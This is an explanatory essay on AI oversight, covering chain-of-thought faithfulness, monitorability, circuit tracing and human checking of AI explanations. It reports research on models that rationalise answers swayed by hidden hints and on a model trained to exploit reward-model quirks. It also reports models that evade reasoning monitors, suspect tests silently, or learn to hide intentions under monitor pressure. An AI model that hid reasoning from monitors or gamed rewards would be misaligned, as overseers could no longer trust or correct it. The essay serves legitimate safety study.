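They claim only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that a text is unfaithful, not that all written reasoning is faithful. The mediation results support this claim well, but they are less help to the housing office. If a text carries the postcode's influence without naming it, a caseworker can object only to the choice of 1,800, and only if they know that the other figure was the right one.

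### Four properties that need separate evidence

The argument over hints is partly about which question a test answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties and argue that evidence for one doesn't establish another. The housing examples here are illustrations:

| Property | What has to be true | How it could fail at the housing office |
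|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An observer can read some form of the reasoning | The software shows only "approved" |
| Faithfulness | The text reflects the computation that produced the answer | The postcode decided the claim and the text discusses income |
| Monitorability | A given checker detects a given property better than a simple baseline does, on new cases | The text names the wrong income figure, but the checker doesn't notice |
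| Localizability | Researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour | The postcode's influence is spread across the network |

Li and colleagues support the distinction with two case studies. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, examined code for security flaws, and the researchers looked for signs that its stated reasoning matched its internal activity. Simple classifiers could detect from that activity whether the written reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so this result may show only that the activity reflected words the model had just processed.

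An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. Li and colleagues suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the researchers didn't correct for running several tests.

Next they tested whether a monitor could judge the analyses. The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models that voted on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade in 42% of 59 cases, while always voting "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Those cases deliberately overrepresented the monitor's errors, so 42% doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary work.

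Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One that it passed attributed a security flaw to null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in C. According to the analysis, an early null character would make the program reserve too little space and then copy too much text into it. But the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits.

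A second human expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the first, so the task wasn't hopeless. A jury of models from three companies was also better at separating correct analyses from the rest, with 71% accuracy against a baseline of 53%, although one model often failed to return a usable vote.

Li and colleagues conclude that a monitor's failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. They are right, because the jury failed even though it had the reference answer. Their evidence that the reasoning was faithful is much weaker.

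In the second case study, the researchers gave DeepSeek-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, each with a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer 112 times, and in 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the note. For example, it correctly linked Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem to pilgrimage, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the note endorsed that answer. It didn't switch when the same wrong answer was presented as the user's own opinion.

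GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, had to identify which answers the note had changed. It classified all 22 test cases correctly. However, it had the answer key, and every changed answer was wrong while every unchanged one was right. A rule that ignored the reasoning and compared the final answer with the key would also have scored 22 out of 22.

About 73% of the texts the researchers examined mentioned the professor. This figure can't be compared directly with the 25% and 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, because most of the texts came from questions where the note hadn't changed the answer. A mention also doesn't show how the note affected the model. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the switch failed, which could mean that the influence is spread out or that the methods are too weak. So the monitor's perfect score isn't evidence that the texts were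 faithful, or that anyone understands why the model defers to professors.

Li and colleagues want people who claim that a model can be overseen through its reasoning to say which steps in their argument have been tested and which are assumed. Their example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Their own study would support using the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answers. Even the supported use is limited, because a university that already has the answer key can find the wrong answers without a monitor.

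### Tasks that force the reasoning into the text

A more hopeful argument for reading chains of thought is that if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the steps it needs have to appear in the text, where a monitor can look for them. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished text that performs a computation from text that rationalises. They argued that monitorability matters more than faithfulness when someone monitors a system as it runs. For example, if a model needed to write out many steps to plan a theft, the text would contain evidence of the plan even if it omitted much else.

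*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research that fits this argument. A model's written reasoning influenced its answer more when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically for reasoning. Large models without that training tended to answer without relying on what they had written.

The argument gives the least assurance for routine decisions. A current model needs almost no working to compare an income with a limit, so it could decide a housing claim, and even use the applicant's postcode, without writing any of its reasoning down. A twenty-year forecast of housing need might require some written reasoning. How far a task's difficulty ensures this also depends on what models can do without writing, which has changed quickly.

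### Newer models need to write less

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well models could follow instructions about their own reasoning and found them surprisingly bad at it. OpenAI welcomed the result because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. Models also got worse at this with more training after the initial stage of learning to predict text.

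The picture changed with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability compared with earlier models. It gives OpenAI's own measurements and some by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problems solved without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
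| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |

The minutes measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes people to solve. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. The instructions were about things like using only lowercase letters. Following them is harmless in itself, but it shows that the model is becoming able to shape its reasoning on request. Its control still weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

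Most of the fall in monitorability occurred because Astra, without being asked to hide anything, wrote shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, and more often wrote almost none. Among longer pieces of reasoning, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared. It remained in a few tests, including one with health questions that contained a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently, which is close to how the rationalising system works. Yet Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

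OpenAI also instructed the model to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as the argument from difficulty predicts, but more tasks now fall into that group.

OpenAI wrote that if monitorability kept falling at this rate, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of bad behaviour with its current monitoring. It released Astra anyway because its tests showed the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that model is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

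In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for causes of falling monitorability. They studied two indirect signs of it: what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning.

The first improved as models got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes in architecture. The second could rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text written by other models. Pachocki and colleagues call both signs imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

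The link between better prediction and how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning is awkward for developers, since initial training aims to improve prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the two consistently rise together. draganover urges every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has done, how much its models can do without writing as their prediction improves.

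None of this shows that the models intend to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitoring. It also reports that a smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but the extra text takes time and money. A company that handles millions of requests therefore has a reason to prefer the model that writes less.

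### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Rewarding models for revealing their reasoning can backfire. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still behaving the same way. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure of this kind had that result.

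Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method from October 2026 that uses no monitor. It adds a late stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which in its basic form is

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought and $Y$ is the output. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model writes the same vague paragraph before every decision, reading it removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. Nobody has to label reasoning as good or bad, so there is no particular judge the model could learn to fool.

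The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models tested whose training had made it harder to monitor. Training had compressed one model's reasoning, taught another to evade a monitor, and changed how the third reasoned through the use of synthetic documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

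This is encouraging because it shows the decline can be reversed, at least in models researchers have set up for such experiments. It's an open question whether this would work on a model like Astra without reducing its abilities.

The method also rewards text that helps readers predict the output, even if the text isn't faithful. Anyone who reads the rationalising system's "income 1,800, limit 2,000" can predict an approval, but learns nothing about the postcode. Training of this kind could make it easier to see what a model is about to do without making the reason any clearer.

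### What a summary leaves out

All these tests examine the reasoning that the model wrote. Users of commercial systems often see a summary instead, and sometimes only an explanation written for them afterwards. Li and colleagues treat the original reasoning, the summary and the later explanation as different kinds of evidence, each further from the model's computation than the last, and warn that every rewriting can remove information or add distortions.

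A summary of the reasoning may drop expressions of doubt, abandoned approaches and corrections, which a checker would use to judge how firmly the reasoning supports the answer. The summary may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or contain claims that the original doesn't support. Li and colleagues argue this from the nature of summaries and didn't test it.

Suppose the housing model writes in its full reasoning that the payslip has two income figures, that it is unclear which one the rules count, and that most applicants from this postcode qualify, and then settles on 1,800. A summary might read: "Compared the household's income of 1,800 with the limit of 2,000 for three people." This accurately describes the last step, but it omits the uncertainty about the income figure and the remark about the postcode, each of which would have given a caseworker reason to check the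 payslip.

Summaries also make the faithfulness tests harder to run from outside the company. If a researcher plants a hint in the question and the summary doesn't mention it, the researcher can't tell without the original text whether the model left the hint out of its reasoning or the summarizer dropped it. A summary that does mention the hint is also uncertain evidence, because the summarizer may have had access to the question.

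Summaries can still be useful, since raw reasoning can be hard to read. The UK institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People could generally follow it, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning, only some of which could be understood from context. A summary can turn such phrases into ordinary sentences, but a reader who sees only the summary can't know how much of its meaning was in the original.

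The institute had meant to use summaries to monitor the model's reasoning in its cybersecurity evaluations, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated tasks.

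## Tracing the computation inside a neural network

A model's written reasoning, or a summary of it, can leave out a factor such as a postcode, but if that factor changed the answer, it must have passed through the model's computation. Between input and output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and whoever runs the network can record them all. The recording is complete and accurate, but nobody can read it in raw form. Researchers make it readable by simplifying it, which can lose or distort part of what produced the answer.

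### What a model represents and what it uses

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something people recognise, such as Texas or high blood pressure. Single neurons, whose outputs make up the activations, are a poor guide to features because most respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers can look for a particular piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts it from the activations. If a probe can predict a household's income, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, if a model reads a whole application form but decides on income alone, a probe could probably still recover the postcode from its activations.

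Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a feature by suppressing, strengthening or replacing it while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. Early results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggest that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict which interventions will change the model's behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that could be active without influencing the model's answer. Another team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to exploit supposed quirks in the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. A feature representing these quirks was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, so they couldn't tell from its presence which answers it had influenced.

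When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The quirk features contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the contribution came from ordinary cooking features that led directly to "chocolate". But suppressing the quirk features changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can therefore show that a feature affected the answer without showing that it was the main cause.

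### Building a graph for one answer

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one token of a model's output and how those features influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applies the method to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

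The first step is to train a more readable replacement for part of the model. Language models of this type have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The replacement substitutes features for the MLP layers:

$$\mathbf a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf a^{\ell'}$$

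Here $\mathbf x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf a^{\ell}$ is the activity of the features there. JumpReLU sets weak activity to zero. The estimate $\hat{\mathbf y}^{\ell}$ of the original MLP layer's output combines features from that layer and all earlier ones, and the matrices $W$ contain the learned weights. Training penalises inaccurate estimates and having many features active at once. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

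Next, the researchers fit the replacement to the prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, hold them fixed, and add an error term wherever the replacement's estimate was off. The result reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention fixed, the researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to another:

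$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The influence $A_{s\to t}$ of source $s$ on target $t$ is the source's activity $a_s$ times the weight $w_{s\to t}$ of the connection between them, and the target's total input $h_t$ is the sum of these influences. For example, the input to a "say Austin" feature can be divided into contributions from "Texas", "capital", and error terms that nobody can interpret.

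Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the most influential ones. They can usually remove about nine in ten nodes (features and other elements of the graph) while losing about 20% of what the graph explains. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for how much of the important input it accounted for, and the score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. A researcher then labels the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and groups similar features.

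The Dallas graph contains the two steps a person might take, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin." It also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin," so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model did use Texas as an intermediate step. Changes in the output are the best evidence because the way the researchers intervene guarantees some of the internal effects that the graph predicts.

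### One way to add and another way to explain it

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from how it learned to add.

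The explanation is sound and anyone can use it to confirm 95, but it is a poor guide to how the model might fail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't exact, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

Researchers can trace a much smaller network more fully. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) cites an analysis by Quirke and Barez of a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. They showed that it fails on sums that a random test would seldom include, such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four digits.

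### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced chains of thought. In one problem, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8 and continued to the user's answer. The graph shows it dividing 4 by 5 to find the intermediate value it needed. (The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so the invented value looks plausible.)

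Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. In a comparison case, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it really computing the root of 64. When the researchers changed the suggested answer in both problems, the model always arrived at the user's suggestion for the cosine and the correct answer for the square root.

That last test needs no access to the model's internals, and it would have exposed the dependence on the user by itself. The graph also shows how the dependence worked, but not why the model took the suggestion into account. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, so the example provides little evidence of how well the method would expose an unsuspected fault.

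A medical example is closer to the decisions an organisation might delegate. Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes. It had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The graph linked her pregnancy and blood pressure to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and linked preeclampsia to its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku chose decreased appetite instead, which fits gallbladder and bile duct disease, the other diagnosis it had represented.

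In that case the model seems to have reached the right answer through sound reasoning. In another, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. But the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for acute heart disease, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against the other.

### How much the graphs leave out

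These are the researchers' chosen successes. The two March 2025 papers give the following figures:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried that gave satisfying insight | Haiku | about 25% |
| Error in reproducing the MLP layers' output | Haiku | 21.7% |
| The same error | 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
| Replacement model chose the same next token | 18-layer research model | 50% |
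| Influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features, in one example graph | 18-layer research model | 61% |
| Time for a trained person to understand a graph | Haiku | 1 to 2 hours |

The 25% is the researchers' rough judgement. The 50% comes from a deliberately hard set of tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without great confidence. When the replacement model's output differs from the original's, error terms can correct the difference for one prompt, but the rest of the graph may still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, found that the method can reveal interesting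 structure, but also reported hints that replacement models may break a mechanism into parts differently.

Fixing the attention patterns causes another gap. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" in its answer back to the "B" in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

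The graphs also include only active features. If the housing model should have detected a missing payslip but didn't, the important fact would be that a warning feature was inactive, and the graph would omit that feature by default.

Each graph explains a single token, so the work grows with the length of the reasoning. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs. At one to two hours per graph, that would take one person half a year to a year of full-time work, not including any testing.

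### What later methods have changed

Later work has narrowed the attention gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) breaks down the scores that determine where a model attends into contributions from pairs of features. On the question about the war, the researchers found that the model attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Weakening that feature on B and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer. The method still requires manual inspection to find out why the model ignored other parts of the text. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for this research, now offers tools that include attention in the graphs.

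Labelling now takes much less human work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their program groups neurons by what activates them and what they promote. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description. On the state-capitals task, predictions of what activates a group correlated with its real behaviour about equally well whether the labels were automatic (0.77) or human (0.78). For predictions of a group's effects on the output, the automatic labels did better (0.81 against 0.65).

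Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in attribution graphs, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. The language model found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, but its labels were too coarse to capture how a model does arithmetic. They also had it label the graphs of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and a second model picked ten for people to review. Two of the ten were interesting, including one in which features for rivers were active before the model being studied wrote "Fork" after "North", although the text hadn't mentioned water. They studied only one small model with short prompts, so it isn't clear how well the approach would work on a current commercial model.

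At those prices, labelling the graphs for a 1,000-token chain of thought would cost roughly \$50 to \$600, not including building the replacement model and testing the results. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work for long reasoning by tracing only selected tokens and combining them into a graph for each sentence. However, this could miss an influence that enters at an unselected token.

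A different approach translates activations into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

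A description can score well without being true, and some contain invented details. For a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. The descriptions also report what an activation seems to contain, which, as with probes, doesn't show that the model uses it. To check whether the model used a planned rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in a description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the difference to alter the activation. The model's rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

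MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes a July 2026 method that measures how a model's activations affect its later output to find concepts the model is ready to put into words. The measure averages over many contexts, so it can't by itself establish what mattered in one decision.

### Audits and routine decisions

Cost alone no longer rules out tracing every housing decision. If the model outputs only "approved" or "refused", one graph might cover the decision, and labelling it could cost less than a dollar. The bigger problem is the limit on what the office could conclude from the graph. A strong path from the postcode to "approved" would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The absence of such a path would be only weak evidence that postcode played no part, because its influence could have passed through the error terms or attention. A caseworker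 with a payslip can determine in about a minute whether the family qualifies.

Tracing also requires access to a model's weights. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for tracing models whose weights are public. An office that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to trace it.

Internal tracing is more useful for investigating a suspicious pattern. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Prose descriptions of its activations suggested that it had classified one user, who wrote in English, as a Russian speaker on slight evidence. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The researchers could confirm the fault in the data, so the descriptions only had to suggest where to look.

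The housing office's supplier could likewise trace a few odd approvals, notice the postcode's influence, and then run thousands of applications with the postcode changed and the income kept the same. The second stage takes little compute and doesn't require interpreting activations, but someone has to suspect the postcode first.

Audits can also show when a model's behaviour in tests may not be representative. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never mentioned the suspicion. These percentages depend on descriptions that can be wrong, so they are stronger evidence that the rates differ than of the exact rates.

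Audits find problems much less reliably than the success stories suggest. Anthropic had an automated auditor look for the hidden motive that researchers had built into the chocolate-recommending model. With prose descriptions of activations, the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Lindsey and colleagues likewise wrote that if their graphs revealed no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

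## Can people and automated checkers find the faulty step?

Most people who have to check an AI system's decision will see an answer, some account of the reasons, and perhaps the documents behind the decision, but never the system's activations. Whether they find a fault depends largely on how much work it takes to look for one.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's advice. It compares two explanations that look alike. In the first, a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In the second, a system rates a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects,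 but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover the error, the reader has to read the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A system claims that the maze has a way out and highlights a path. Anyone can follow the path to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If it crosses a wall, the person learns only that this path fails, because there may be another. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them does little to show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

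Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. In 24 of them, the explanation gave people no real way to verify the advice, and usually just listed the features that had influenced the system. In 21 of those, people working with the system did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. In the five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the system outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, which may have favoured their theory.

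An explanation that people can check is useful even if the system is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would accept the right answers and classify the other images themselves, reaching an accuracy of $0.1+0.9\times0.8=82\%$.

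Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than verifiability for a single decision, so the rationalising system's trace would be enough for the family earning 1,800. Their argument doesn't cover debugging and audits, where someone wants to know how the system will behave on other cases.

### The cost of checking and the cost of starting again

Suppose a caseworker needs time $S$ to decide a claim from scratch and time $V$ to check the system's trace, and the system is right with probability $p$. If the check catches every error and raises no false alarms, and the caseworker redoes the wrong claims, the average time per claim is

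$$V+(1-p)S$$

This is less than $S$ whenever $V<pS$.

For example, a caseworker needs an hour to work out a self-employed applicant's income from 60 pages of bank statements. If the trace lists the twelve payments the system counted, with page numbers, the caseworker can confirm them in five minutes. If the system is right 90% of the time and the caseworker redoes the rest by hand, the average is 11 minutes per case.

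But the system may have overlooked a thirteenth payment. Page numbers let a reader quickly check the twelve payments listed in the trace, but finding a missing one requires reading all 60 pages, which takes the hour that the trace was meant to save.

The office could instead require a trace that lists every payment in and out, marks which ones count as income, and shows that all the payments add up to the change in the account's balance. A simple program could check the sum, which would usually be wrong if a payment were missing. The caseworker would still have to judge whether the system had marked the right payments as income.

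### What happens when people see explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets, using tasks in which participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered logic questions. They chose an AI system about as accurate as the participants, so that the two together might do better than either alone. People with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

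That effect can look like an improvement. Suppose caseworkers review 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right, and explanations make them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. They accept eight more right ones and two more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by six points even though they catch fewer errors. If only half the recommendations were right, the same change would leave their accuracy unchanged. Fok and Weld point out that in the earlier studies where explanations helped, the system was much more accurate than the people, who would have done better still by accepting every recommendation.

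One remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants making decisions about food. One had people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Together, these methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with just showing an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Staff at a housing office with a backlog would probably resist such methods too.

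Another remedy is to make checking easier. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Highlighting a path reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard, because following the path took much less effort than solving the maze. It made little difference on easy mazes. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when they could earn more money for being right. Some apparent blind trust is therefore a sensible response to the effort checking takes, which an employer can change.

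In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is only partly reassuring, because it depends on the model making a visible mistake. The errors that Sheng and colleagues' judges found were mostly gaps in arguments, which are easier to overlook than contradictions.

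### People reading a model's reasoning

Most of these experiments used short explanations, but a model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words, with repeated checks and abandoned attempts. Researchers have therefore tried to make it easier to read.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people DeepSeek R1's reasoning on three problems: a sum about hair clips, a question about the dates of a medieval war, and a logic puzzle about four houses. Each person saw one trace as plain text and the other two in interactive layouts. For the layouts, a second language model had sorted the steps into phases, such as first solution and verification, and summarized each phase. One layout showed the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline. Readers could open a phase to see the original text.

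| Median result or count | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's summary, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The layouts made the reasoning easier to follow, and one participant called the plain text "a book without chapters". But the layouts didn't save a significant amount of time or help people judge the answers. Felder and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to easy questions. People can check a sum like 48 + 24 without a trace, so the study can't show whether a better layout would help them find a fault in hard reasoning.

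Participants rated the logical soundness of the reasoning at a median of 5 out of 5 in the block layout and 4 in plain text, although the underlying traces were the same. With 18 participants, the difference could be chance, but a tidy presentation might make reasoning seem sounder than it is.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that links reasoning to evidence. It splits an argument into parts, such as assumptions and consequences, which the user can edit. For each claim, it finds passages in the user's documents and marks them as supporting, neutral or contradictory. Thirteen people used Criticality for one business decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another, then wrote down their reasons. Raters who didn't know which tool had been used preferred the reasons written with Criticality. This is evidence of better arguments, but it doesn't establish that the decisions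 were right.

In the interviews that Chang and colleagues held before building the system, a professional complained that chatbots cite a report without saying where in it to look. This professional wanted to see the exact table and data point, which is the kind of trace that Fok and Weld's argument favours.

Finding the faulty step is hard even for experts. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently mark 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first to go wrong. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64%. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether a false start counts as an error if the model later drops it.

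### How a program scores the steps

An automated checker can read every trace, whereas no office could afford to pay people to do so. The simplest kind is a language model instructed to find the first false step. A more specialised kind is trained on examples with each step labelled, and it scores each step of a new trace from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The first step that scores below a chosen threshold is the checker's estimate of where the reasoning failed.

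The threshold matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the trace. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 31% of twelve-step traces that contain no errors. A lower threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight language models as checkers on their 237 physics solutions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with a false step somewhere. The checkers first saw only the question and the complete solution:

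| Checker | Faulty solutions flagged | Faultless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% |
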